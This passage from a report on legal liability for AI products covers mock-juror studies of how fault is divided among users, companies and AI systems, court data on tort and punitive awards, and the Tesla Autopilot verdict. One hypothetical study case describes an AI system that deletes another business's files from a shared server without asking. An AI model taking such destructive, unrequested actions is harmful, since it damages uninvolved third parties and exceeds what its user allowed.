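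The camera matters most for incentives. If people assign more fault to a car that crashed despite having the camera, buying the camera prevents some accidents but makes the remaining ones more expensive for the manufacturer. The manufacturer would still buy it if it prevented enough accidents. If people assign less fault to the better-equipped car, the manufacturer has fewer accidents and pays less for each one.

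### When jurors blame the AI itself

The law does not assign fault to an AI system, because it is not a legal person. It can't be a defendant or pay damages, and the verdict form has no line for it. Nguyen and colleagues asked what happens to the blame that jurors would have assigned to the system. In their cases, one company, which they call the deployer, had both developed the system and offered it to the public.

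The participants were 199 Americans recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. They were taught a simplified legal test, under which a party was at fault if it had not taken reasonable care, if reasonable care would probably have prevented the harm, and if harm of that kind was foreseeable. Each participant decided two of four cases, and the victim lost $100,000 in every case.

- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan cloned an influencer's voice with several programs, one of them a generative AI system, and posted recordings in which she seemed to have been kidnapped. A scammer used one to get money from her husband. Nobody could tell which program had made it.
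- **Weight-loss plan.** A man asked a friend for help losing weight. The friend passed on an AI system's diet plan, which told people with kidney conditions to see a doctor first, and suggested adding a weekly fast. The man had a kidney condition and ignored the warning. The fasting, not the diet, put him in the hospital.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploaded a novelist's unpublished book to an AI system. The company trained the system on users' files unless they opted out, and the system later reproduced long excerpts for strangers. The publisher canceled the book deal.
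- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website. It deleted old files from a server he shared with an electronics store, without asking him, and most of the files belonged to the store.

In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The AI received some fault in just under 40% of answers for each of the manuscript and data cases, where it had helped cause the harm, compared with 16% for the kidnapping case and 10% for the diet case. Participants' tendency to see everyday AI systems as having plans or feelings was at most weakly related to blaming the AI.

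In the second phase, Nguyen and colleagues told participants that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide 100% of the fault among the other three parties. Three participants who had given identical answers about the manuscript in the first phase divided the fault differently in the second. The last column shows what the company would owe if each defendant paid only for its own share.

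| | Victim | Company | User | AI | Company owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | |
| Participant A, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | | $55,000 |
| Participant B, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | | $47,000 |
| Participant C, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | | $30,000 |

Participant A moved all of the AI's fault to the company. A good argument for this is that an employer is normally liable for an employee's whole share, so a company that replaces the employee with an AI system should perhaps be liable for the AI's share. Participant B increased everyone else's share in proportion, as many American courts and statutes do when a wrongdoer can't pay. Participant C moved the AI's 15% to the victim and the user and reduced the company's share by another 10 percentage points.

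Nguyen and colleagues call this movement "blame leakage". In 71 of the 97 answers that had assigned the AI any fault (73%), the company did not take on all of that fault. The extra blame went to the user alone in 31 of these answers, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17. If the benchmark is instead proportional rescaling, as in Participant B's answer, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

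The 27% figure is the better measure of a tendency to spare the company. The 73% includes Participant B, who kept the original balance between the three parties, and counting that participant makes sense only if one assumes that the company should take all of the AI's fault. Even the 27% does not show that companies benefit on average, because other participants could have given the company more than its proportional share. The study also had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers while keeping the option of blaming the AI, and some people might have changed their minds anyway.

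Most participants never blamed the AI, so among all the answers that passed the checks, leakage occurred in about 7% by the stricter measure and about 18% by the looser one. These figures would presumably have been higher if all the cases had resembled the last two. The participants did not deliberate, and jurors in a real trial would never have the option of blaming the AI, so they would start with the second question.

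### What a smaller share does to incentives

In the earlier chatbot example, an accident causes $100 million in harm. Suppose the developer pays the same percentage of that harm however careful it was, and that the percentage comes from one of the three answers about the manuscript. At Participant A's 55%, the developer's cheapest choice is light care, with a total expected cost of $1.05 million. At Participant B's 47% and Participant C's 30%, its cheapest choice is no care at all. Thorough care, the best choice for society, is cheapest for the developer only if it pays more than 60% of the harm.

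The result changes if the developer's share of the fault depends on how much care it took. If jurors assign the developer 55% after no care or light care but only 30% after thorough care, thorough care costs it $0.95 million and becomes the cheapest choice. Jurors can therefore put much of the fault on users and still give developers good incentives, as long as they assign a careful developer a noticeably smaller share than a careless one.

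There is some evidence that people base fault on who should have prevented the harm and who could have. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants both questions. Where two parties had both contributed unintentionally and one ranked higher on these questions, that party received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the fault percentages were shuffled at random. In the data case, the company could easily have made its system ask before deleting files, and would have been harder to blame if it had.

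Stojilović and colleagues similarly found that human and machine drivers received less blame if they had tried to prevent the crash. But neither experiment compared a developer that had invested heavily in safety with an otherwise identical one that hadn't.

A developer can also reduce its share of the blame without making anything safer. It might require users to approve every action, or end each answer about medicines with advice to ask a pharmacist. Such measures can prevent injuries if users have the time and knowledge to catch mistakes. If users approve everything without reading it, the approval step mainly gives the company someone else to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the user's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Avery's results suggest that jurors may not notice the difference between preventing injuries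 and shifting blame unless an expert points it out. The developer's lawyers might also describe the system as an independent agent that behaved unexpectedly, though this would invite the question of why the company released it.

How much the developer saves depends on the state. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole award from any defendant who is partly at fault. If the user in the manuscript case had no money, Participant C's verdict would cost the company $75,000 under this rule instead of $30,000. Shifting blame from the AI to the user would then save the company nothing, but shifting it to the victim would still reduce what the company owes. A few states deny compensation to a victim who bears any fault, so the novelist would get nothing there under any of the three verdicts.

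In the third phase, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether jurors who knew about these rules would adjust their percentages to help the victim. They explained such rules to participants and showed them how much money each division of fault would produce. Participants' percentages crossed the threshold at which a rule would change the outcome in only 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had learned only about rules without such a threshold. One participant lowered the victim's share of fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to recover, and gave the same reasons as before. Across all the rules, the share of outcomes favorable to the victim rose by 3.9 percentage points, and the true effect could be close to zero. Neither developers nor victims in states with strict rules against plaintiffs can therefore assume that juries will adjust their percentages to undo those rules.

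### The prediction of harsh juries

Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, expected jurors to be particularly hard on self-driving cars and to award punitive damages against their makers more often, and in larger amounts, than in earlier vehicle cases. One reason they gave is that a self-driving car can detect and avoid more hazards than a person can, so a plaintiff's lawyer can argue after almost any crash that the car should have avoided it. Accidents might become less common while manufacturers' liability rises.

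In 2018, a self-driving Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed an unlit road in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. A human driver would probably have hit her too, but the car's sensors had reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, and Uber had disabled the automatic braking. In 2017, a motorcyclist ran into a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt in San Francisco. The police found him solely at fault, but he sued General Motors and the company settled. Neither case reached a jury. Both are consistent with companies fearing harsh jurors, whether or not the jurors would have been harsh.

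The experiments with judges support part of the prediction. The judges assigned more fault to a driverless car than to a human driver for the same accident, even though they had read that both kinds of car were equally safe overall. Their average award for pain and suffering was also higher when the car had no driver, but the medians were equal, which suggests that the typical victim would gain little.

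The prediction is less accurate for generative AI. Nguyen and colleagues included two cases, one about a fake kidnapping and one about a weight-loss plan, in which the evidence did not connect the company's system to the harm. Participants in one group assigned the company no fault in 44 of 52 answers about the kidnapping and 49 of 54 about the weight-loss plan, whereas jurors who were simply hostile to AI companies would have blamed the company anyway. The case descriptions made the lack of causation very clear, which a real trial might not. Where the system had contributed to the harm, some participants assigned the company less blame than they had first given its product.

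These results do not refute Marchant and Bazzi, who were writing about vehicles. Nguyen and colleagues had no human-only version of their cases, so they could not measure whether people treat AI more harshly than a person who made the same mistake. They also fixed the amount of the loss and did not let participants award punitive damages. The experiments with self-driving taxis did not measure punitive damages either. The prediction about punitive damages, which should worry a developer most, therefore remains untested.

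A chatbot developer's position may also change as its products do more on their own. Reyes chose to take the tablets, so jurors can blame her. If an AI agent had reordered her prescriptions while she slept, she would look more like the pedestrian in front of the driverless taxi, and the developer would gain much less from blaming the user.

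## What court records show about actual awards

Mock jurors' dollar awards were erratic and possibly too high. Court records show what real juries awarded after full trials, but only for a small share of disputes. Only about 3% of the civil cases that state courts closed in 2005 had gone to trial, and the terms of settlements are usually private.

The best national figures come from the Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the U.S. Department of Justice, which used court clerks' files to survey civil trials in state courts for 1992, 1996, 2001 and 2005. The last survey is now 21 years old, and newer figures come mostly from commercial databases, which are less complete.

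### Ordinary verdicts

*Civil Bench and Jury Trials in State Courts, 2005* (Langton and Cohen 2008) estimates from survey data that state courts held 26,950 tort, contract and property trials in 2005. Juries decided 90% of the tort trials. Across all three types of trial, 62% of the plaintiffs who won money received $50,000 or less, and about 4% received $1 million or more. The largest award in the sample, $172 million, went to about 116,000 retail workers whose employer had denied them lunch breaks, or roughly $1,500 each.

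| Type of tort trial, 2005 | Plaintiff won | Median award to winners |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle accident | 64% | $15,000 |
| All torts | 52% | $24,000 |
| Medical malpractice | 23% | $400,000 |
| Product liability, except asbestos | 20% | $500,000 |

Reyes's suit would most resemble the cases in the last two rows, which plaintiffs usually lost but which brought large awards when they won. Companies tend to settle the claims they expect to lose, so the 20% win rate at trial is not an injured user's chance of winning. The $500,000 median is also uncertain, because product cases made up less than 2% of all trials, so plaintiffs could have won only about a hundred of them.

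The overall trend in tort awards can mislead a company that makes products. In the 75 most populous counties, the median jury award in tort cases fell from $71,000 in 1992 to $33,000 in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. Car accident cases accounted for most of that decline. In product cases, the median rose from $154,000 to $749,000 over the same period.

Punitive damages were rare. Cohen and Harbacek (2011), in *Punitive Damage Awards in State Courts, 2005*, found them in 5% of the trials that plaintiffs won, and in 3% of the tort trials. The median punitive award was $64,000, and 13% were for $1 million or more. In about three quarters of the cases with both punitive and compensatory damages, the punitive award was no more than three times the compensatory award. The bureau's two reports give different figures for awards above the single-digit ratios that the Supreme Court prefers. Langton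 and Cohen put 17% at ten to one or higher, while the later report put 8% above ten to one.

Courts mostly awarded punitive damages for deliberate wrongdoing. Plaintiffs who won intentional tort cases, such as assaults, received them nearly a third of the time, compared with 1% or less in malpractice and car accident cases. But most plaintiffs never asked for punitive damages, and 23% of tort plaintiffs who asked and won received them. That figure is probably more relevant to a developer whose files contain an email like the vice president's.

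### Do juries punish more than judges?

Hastie and Viscusi's proposal to move punitive damages from juries to judges would help defendants only if judges decided them differently. In *Juries, Judges, and Punitive Damages*, Eisenberg, LaFountain and colleagues (2002) compared the two in nearly 9,000 trials held in 45 large counties in 1996. Juries awarded punitive damages in 4.0% of the trials that plaintiffs won, and judges in 3.9%. The median punitive award was 0.50 times the compensation in jury trials and 0.58 times in trials before a judge.

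Hersch and Viscusi (2004), in *Punitive Damages: How Judges and Juries Perform*, used the same 1996 survey but reached the opposite conclusion. They found that juries were significantly more likely than judges to award punitive damages, and awarded larger amounts. They also identified 63 punitive awards of $100 million or more, 95% of them made by juries. The size of these awards was not significantly correlated with compensatory damages.

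Part of the disagreement comes from case selection. Judges try mostly contract disputes, while juries try mostly injury cases, and plaintiffs demand more money in the cases that go to juries. In the 1996 data, compensatory awards averaged $1.05 million from juries and $152,000 from judges. If juries hear most of the cases with enormous stakes, they will make most of the enormous awards, even if judges would have awarded as much in the same cases. Hersch and Viscusi reported that their results held up when they controlled for the choice between judge and jury, but such controls can miss differences that the survey did not record, such as how badly the defendant had behaved.

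The two groups also measured different things. Eisenberg and colleagues compared punitive awards at the same level of compensation, whereas Hersch and Viscusi pointed out that juries also award more compensation, which in turn raises the punitive award. Suppose a jury would award $2 million in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages, and a judge would award half as much of each. The ratio of punitive damages to compensation is the same, but the total, which matters more for a company's budget, is $3 million with the jury and $1.5 million with the judge.

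The comparison of how often judges and juries award punitive damages is sensitive to small numbers, because the 1996 data included only 176 such awards. The survey also sampled an unusually small share of trials in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. After weighting to correct for this, judges awarded punitive damages in about 5.5% of cases plaintiffs won, and juries in 4.4%. Without Harris County, the rates were 3.2% for judges and 4.0% for juries.

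Eisenberg and colleagues also worked with the logarithms of awards, which suits data that range from a few thousand dollars to many millions. On that scale, a prediction that is off by a factor of ten counts as the same error whether the award was $10,000 or $10 million. Compensatory awards alone accounted for 67% of the variation in judges' punitive awards and 46% of the variation in juries', so jury awards followed a pattern, but less closely than judges' awards did. Eisenberg and colleagues calculated that very few jury awards fell outside the range that judges might have awarded, though even one of these could seriously harm the company that had to pay it.

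Later surveys disagree on whether juries award more punitive damages than judges. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2006), in *Juries, Judges, and Punitive Damages*, found that judges and juries had similar ratios of punitive to compensatory damages in the 1992, 1996 and 2001 data, and that punitive awards did not rise over that time. In the 2005 data, Eisenberg and Michael Heise found that juries had higher ratios than judges, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Research confirms that juries award higher amounts of punitive damages than judges* (2011). Juries in 2005 awarded punitive damages in 20% of the contract cases that plaintiffs won, compared with 2% for judges, but Cohen and Harbacek found no detectable difference in tort cases.

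A developer sued over an injury therefore has little reason to expect punitive damages more often from a jury than from a judge. It should still expect extreme awards to come from juries, if only because juries try nearly all such suits.

In Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker, the Supreme Court relied on the median ratio of punitive to compensatory damages in samples of verdicts when it limited punitive damages in maritime cases to the amount of compensation. Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages by Numbers*, objected that a median is no basis for an upper limit. By definition, about half of awards have ratios above the median, including many that nobody would call excessive.

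### After the verdict

In 2005, courts adjusted about 2,300 awards, roughly 16% of those that plaintiffs won, before the trial formally ended. More than half of these adjustments were routine reductions for the plaintiff's own fault, like the 20% taken off Reyes's award. Only about 1% resulted from damage caps.

Litigants appeal large awards more often than small ones. Farole and Cohen (2011), in *Appeals of Civil Trials Concluded in 2005*, followed the same trials until March 2010. One side or the other appealed 44% of awards of $1 million or more, compared with 10% of awards below $100,000. Appeals courts reversed or modified the result in 31% of appeals involving awards of at least $100,000 and affirmed it in 32%. The parties withdrew another 22%, usually a sign that they had settled, and courts dismissed most of the rest.

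If the same proportions apply to awards of $1 million or more, appeals courts changed about one in seven of them, and the parties withdrew their appeal in about one in ten. These are rough estimates of how often defendants end up paying less. They include appeals by plaintiffs who wanted more money, and leave out cuts by trial judges and settlements reached before anyone appealed. Farole and Cohen did not follow cases into a second trial or learn the terms of settlements, so their data can't show how much defendants saved.

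### Verdicts above $10 million

Lawyers and insurers call a verdict of $10 million or more a "nuclear verdict". Marathon Strategies (2026) counted a record of nearly 200 against companies in 2025, worth more than $25.6 billion in total. The firm's figures for 2024, reported in Insurance Journal (2025), were 135 verdicts worth $31.3 billion. The number of verdicts rose by 41% while their total value fell by 18%, so the average dropped from about $230 million to about $135 million. A few verdicts above $1 billion can affect the total more than dozens of smaller ones.

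Marathon is a communications firm that advises companies on publicity around lawsuits. Another widely quoted count comes from the Institute for Legal Reform, an arm of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. It put the median nuclear verdict from 2013 to 2022 at $21 million and the average at $89 million, according to Claims Journal (2025). Both organizations benefit from alarm about juries, which is a reason to check what their counts leave out, though it doesn't make the counts wrong. A count of large verdicts omits the trials that companies won, and it records what jurors awarded rather than what anyone paid. Because the $10 million threshold is fixed, inflation also pushes more verdicts over it every year.

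The underlying databases also have gaps. Eisenberg and colleagues compared court clerks' lists with commercial verdict reporters in several counties and found that the reporters sometimes missed about half the cases. Reporters that depend on lawyers to send in results tend to overstate how often plaintiffs win and how much they get.

*Quantifying Social Inflation in Liability Insurance with Advanced Statistical Methods* (Fung, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the recent growth is real. It uses 74,188 cases from VerdictSearch, a commercial database that Marathon also uses. All amounts in the table are in December 2024 dollars.

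| Year | Cases in database | Median award to winners | 95th percentile of awards | Median settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 10,025 | $130,000 | $13.5 million | $520,000 |
| 2014 | 5,485 | $200,000 | $23.0 million | $280,000 |
| 2019 | 3,168 | $240,000 | $39.7 million | $680,000 |
| 2024 | 1,303 | $1.79 million | $163 million | $1.03 million |

The median award rose almost fourteenfold while the number of cases fell by 87%. The remaining cases involved more deaths, more defendants and more expert witnesses. If small cases disappear from a database, its median rises even when juries haven't changed. Fung and colleagues therefore adjusted for the state, the injuries, the type of case and other recorded facts. Their index of total payments to plaintiffs was ten times as high in 2024 as in 2009 before adjustment, and about three times as high after it. All of the adjusted growth came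 after 2019, when the adjusted index was slightly below its 2009 level. Adjusted verdicts more than doubled between 2020 and 2024. Adjusted settlements rose much less, and the increases were often not statistically significant.

A 2024 RAND study drew on the same database and found growth earlier. According to Risk & Insurance's *Increases in Trial Awards, Claims Severity Add to Evidence of Social Inflation* (2024), RAND estimated that awards in injury and death cases rose by 7.6% a year between 2010 and 2019, after adjusting for inflation and type of case, nearly doubling over the period. The two studies covered different cases, and the index from Fung and colleagues also includes settlements, which may explain some of the difference.

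The two studies also differ on whether awards have grown faster against companies than against other defendants. RAND found that awards against organizations grew at about the same rate as awards against others, according to PropertyCasualty360's *An empirical look at social inflation* (2024), while Fung and colleagues found faster growth in cases with corporate defendants. The evidence that juries have become harsher toward companies in particular is therefore recent and comes from a shrinking, unrepresentative set of cases.

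Insurers' payments have grown more slowly than verdicts. RAND estimated that the average bodily injury claim grew by about 2.7% a year over the same decade for certain commercial and car policies. Consumer Federation of America (2023) argued that insurers themselves caused the price rises they blame on juries. By its figures, payments on commercial vehicle policies had risen by about 34% in a decade and premiums by about 70%. Even if insurers are responsible for the increases, a developer would still have to pay the higher premium.

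Limits on punitive damages would not affect most of the largest verdicts. Haynes Boone's *The Escalation of Nuclear Verdicts and Actions to Curb Them* (2025) cites a study in which 74% of nuclear verdicts consisted entirely of compensatory damages, so the constitutional ratio and most of the state caps described earlier would not apply to them. Half of the nuclear verdicts came from California, Florida, New York and Texas, which have about a third of the country's population.

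### One claim or a thousand

In federal courts, the average award can rise much more than the typical one. The average jury award to winning plaintiffs rose from $4.3 million in 2019 to $16.2 million in 2024, according to Risk & Insurance's *Federal Lawsuit Damages Hit Record Highs as 'Social Inflation' Claims Gain Data* (2025). The median damage award for 2020 to 2024 was only about 12% higher than for the previous five years.

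Which of the two a company should plan around depends on how many claims it faces. Suppose a plaintiff has a 20% chance of winning at trial, and 95% of winners receive $500,000 while the other 5% receive $50 million. A company with one such claim has an 80% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $50 million. Its expected cost is $595,000, an amount it will never pay. It would make sense for the company to insure against the large award or settle.

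A chatbot developer with a thousand such claims could expect to lose 200 trials. If it budgeted $500,000 for each loss, it would set aside $100 million, but its expected cost is $595 million because about ten of the awards would be for $50 million. If the trials were independent, the total would usually fall between $300 million and $900 million. The $50 million verdicts, which would look like rare bad luck to a company with one claim, would make up most of this developer's fairly predictable total.

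But claims about the same chatbot would not be independent, because every jury would see the same test report and the same email. In the extreme case, there is a 20% chance that every jury finds the developer liable and an 80% chance that none does. The expected cost is still $595 million, but the developer pays either nothing or about $3 billion. If it has only $1 billion, it is judgment-proof for the remaining $2 billion or so.

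The number of claims also changes how much is worth spending on safety or paperwork. Halving the chance of losing is worth about $300,000 to the company with one claim, which might not cover the lawyers' time. It is worth about $300 million to the developer with a thousand claims, and a filter that prevented half of the injuries would save the same amount. A persuasive memo would probably cost far less than the filter, and the developer's lawyers could use it in every trial.

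## Verdicts on driver assistance and social media design, 2023 to 2026

The court surveys end too early to include trials over driver-assistance software or the algorithms that recommend social media content to teenagers. Juries have decided a few such cases since 2023, and these are the closest guide so far to a trial over a chatbot. Driver-assistance software, like Reyes's chatbot, does part of a task, and the user is expected to catch its mistakes.

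### Tesla's early wins

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. When people sue over a crash, Tesla usually blames the driver. This defense succeeded in its first two trials, both in California in 2023. In one of them, the first over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking, and the jury readily cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla had settled at least four other suits before trial by August 2025.

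### The crash in Key Largo

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Dillon Angulo and his girlfriend, Naibel Benavides Leon, were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured Angulo.

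McGee's conduct gave Tesla a strong defense. His foot was on the accelerator, which kept the cruise control from braking. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) wrote that the car had given him one audible alert and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. McGee accepted that he was distracted, but testified that he "trusted the technology too much" and had expected the car to brake for an obstacle, according to Axios' *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry*. He had already settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, so Tesla was the only defendant at the Miami trial.

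The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Autopilot lacked three safeguards. Geofencing would have used the car's location to keep Autopilot from running on roads it was not designed for. A camera could have checked whether McGee was watching the road, whereas Tesla's system relied on detecting his hands on the wheel. The car could also have braked automatically for objects outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

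Tesla replied that no car sold in 2019 had all of these features, and that none could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. Florida law tells jurors to judge a design by the technical knowledge available when the company made the product, which should protect defendants from hindsight. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the jurors used hindsight anyway. This is plausible for the automatic braking but less so for geofencing, because Tesla acknowledged that one hands-free system already had it in 2019.

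After a three-week trial and less than a day of deliberation, the jurors assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The split fits the experiments by Awad and colleagues, in which people blamed the human more than the machine when both made mistakes.

The verdict did not show which of the plaintiffs' theories the jurors accepted. Tesla raised this as a ground for a new trial, but it also makes the verdict hard for other companies to learn from. If the jurors mainly objected to the missing geofence, Tesla might have avoided liability by limiting where Autopilot runs. If they wanted automatic braking for objects outside the lane, the remedy is harder to build, and a car that brakes for imaginary hazards may be hit from behind.

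The victims were also unusual in being bystanders. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing from Tesla. The same defect can therefore cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars if it kills a bystander and nothing if it kills the user. Most people harmed by a chatbot's medical advice would be users, like the driver, while someone whom a user attacked with a chatbot's help would be a bystander, like Benavides.

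### From $129 million to $243 million

The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, including $70 million for Angulo, whose lawyers had asked for $54 million. Tesla's 33% share was about $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Insurance Journal. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

Mike Nelson, a lawyer who has tried other cases against Tesla, saw signs of anger even in the compensatory damages. He told a webinar covered by Carrier Management that angry jurors are "in a way, adding their own punitive damages" before they consider punishment. If he is right, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages understates how much of the money was punishment.

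The ratio of punitive to compensatory damages depends on which compensation figure a court uses. The punitive award is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages but 1.6 times the total. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, used the total, which puts the award under Florida's cap of three times compensation. Using Tesla's share would put it over the cap.

Both sides have a case on whether punitive damages should be compared with the plaintiff's whole loss or only the defendant's share. The argument for the whole loss is that the Supreme Court's test looks at the harm the plaintiff suffered, which was the same whoever had to pay for it. Tesla's supporters rely on Coates v. R.J. Reynolds, in which a smoker's family had won $300,000 in compensation from a tobacco company that was 50% at fault. Florida's highest court compared the punitive damages with the company's $150,000 share. The U.S.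 Chamber of Commerce adds that a company only 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages if the cap applied to the whole loss.

Much of what Tesla will finally pay turns on this dispute. The table shows the main possibilities, leaving out interest and legal fees.

| Result | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
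| The judgment stands | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.1m |
| No punitive damages | $42.6m | $0 | $42.6m |
| No punitive damages, and the lower compensation Tesla asked for | $22.8m | $0 | $22.8m |
| Tesla wins outright | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Tesla and the plaintiffs also disagree about the terms of a pretrial agreement. Tesla says the agreement limited punitive damages to three times Tesla's own share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $172 million, based on the rounded figures in the Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* (2025). The plaintiffs say the limit was three times all of the compensation.

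Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Angulo and Benavides's sister said they had also turned down a lot of money from Tesla, because they wanted the public to know what had happened. Tesla had won both of its earlier trials, though its refusal looks like a blunder in hindsight. If it thought a loss would cost $243 million, refusing made sense as long as it put its chance of losing below about 25%, or somewhat lower after including the cost of the trial. Tesla would still come out ahead in the last three rows of the table.

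If courts calculate the cap on punitive damages from the defendant's share of compensation, each percentage point of fault that jurors moved from Tesla to McGee would cut Tesla's compensation bill by $1.29 million and the cap by $3.87 million. An AI developer under the same rule would have more reason to build a record of warnings and user agreements that could persuade jurors to blame the user, whether or not these prevented any injuries.

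### The crash data

Within moments of the crash, McGee's car sent Tesla a package of data from its cameras and other sensors. The plaintiffs began asking for crash data in May 2023. Tesla told them and the court that it had never received the full package.

In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. They hired a hacker known online as greentheonly to examine a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents. The hacker found the data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on its central database.

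In her April 2025 ruling, *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), Judge Bloom wrote that Tesla had possessed the data all along. The plaintiffs wanted her to rule in their favor without a trial on whether Autopilot was defective, while Tesla called its failure to find the data a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. Thadani and Siddiqui reported that she did not find enough evidence that Tesla had acted on purpose, but ordered it to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data.

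A later, harsher account, Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, says that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations in October 2025. It seems to confuse Benavides, which was in federal court, with a state case. Bolado (2025), in *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*, reported that a Florida state judge sanctioned Tesla that month for repeatedly failing to produce documents on vehicle testing.

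Both sides used the recovered data at trial. A video made from it showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles per hour, the car would have covered those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs argued that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn McGee. Tesla argued that he would have had time to react if he had been watching.

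An alarm at 170 feet would probably have come too late for McGee, who was looking at the floor. Philip Koopman, an engineer who spoke at the same webinar as Nelson, cited a traffic handbook that allows 2.7 seconds for most drivers to notice a hazard and respond, and said that a driver lulled by automation can take far longer. Judging by the data, keeping McGee attentive or keeping Autopilot off that road would likely have helped more than another alarm.

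### What were the jurors punishing?

The jurors had heard about missing safeguards, earlier crashes, statements by Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk, and the lost data. The table shows how the judge allowed the plaintiffs to use each kind of evidence. It is based on Tesla's motion, so it reflects Tesla's side of the case.

| Evidence | For deciding whether Tesla was liable | For deciding punitive damages |
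|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards and weak warnings | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier crashes | Only to show that Tesla knew of them | Yes, as a sign that Tesla had ignored them |
| Musk's statements about Autopilot | Yes, to show what buyers would expect | No |
| Tesla's handling of the crash data | Yes, as a sign that Tesla felt guilty | No |

The judge excluded Musk's statements and the evidence about the lost data from the punitive decision, but the jurors had already heard both. She reasoned that Musk's statements could not have caused the crash because McGee had never heard them. Tesla asked her either to tell the jurors how to treat the data evidence or to declare a mistrial, and she refused to do either. Few people could hear for days that a company had lost the most important record of a fatal crash and then ignore it when deciding how much to punish the company.

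Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' main expert on liability, told the press she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because Tesla covered up data. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". Nelson stressed Musk's role, though the court had reportedly screened out jurors who disliked him. None of them was in the jury room, and Cummings and Tesla both had reasons to emphasize the data. Tesla would have a good ground for a new trial if the verdict was based on evidence the judge had ruled out.

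To award punitive damages, the jurors needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, but they did not have to say which of Tesla's decisions met that standard. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for limits on punitive damages, noted that the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict-liability claims and that the jury made no specific findings about how blameworthy Tesla was.

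Each explanation would give developers a different incentive. If the jurors punished Tesla for the missing safeguards, developers have a reason to add them. If the jurors punished it for knowing about earlier crashes, companies may fix problems sooner or avoid finding out about them. If the jurors were angry about the marketing, companies could advertise more modestly, which helps if users then pay more attention but doesn't make the software itself safer.

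Jurors' anger about the data should encourage companies to preserve evidence and hand it over, but only if they expect to be caught when they don't. The hacker says Tesla has since tightened access to crash data so much that he could not extract it from a similar crash today. A chatbot developer usually keeps its logs on its own servers, so the plaintiff has no physical product, like the crashed car, from which to recover a second copy.

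### The appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), which appears not to have decided the case as of early December 2026.

Tesla mainly argues that McGee alone caused the crash. On punitive damages, it relies on Tesla v. Banner, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected such damages in another Autopilot case. The court did so partly because the system met industry standards and Tesla had warned against misuse. Federal courts normally follow state appeals courts on questions of state law, so Banner may be Tesla's best chance of removing the $200 million in punitive damages. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla.

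The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said in response to the February ruling that Tesla was simply trying to reargue questions the judge had settled before trial. In his view, the evidence showed that Autopilot and Tesla's exaggeration of its abilities had both played an essential part in Benavides's death.

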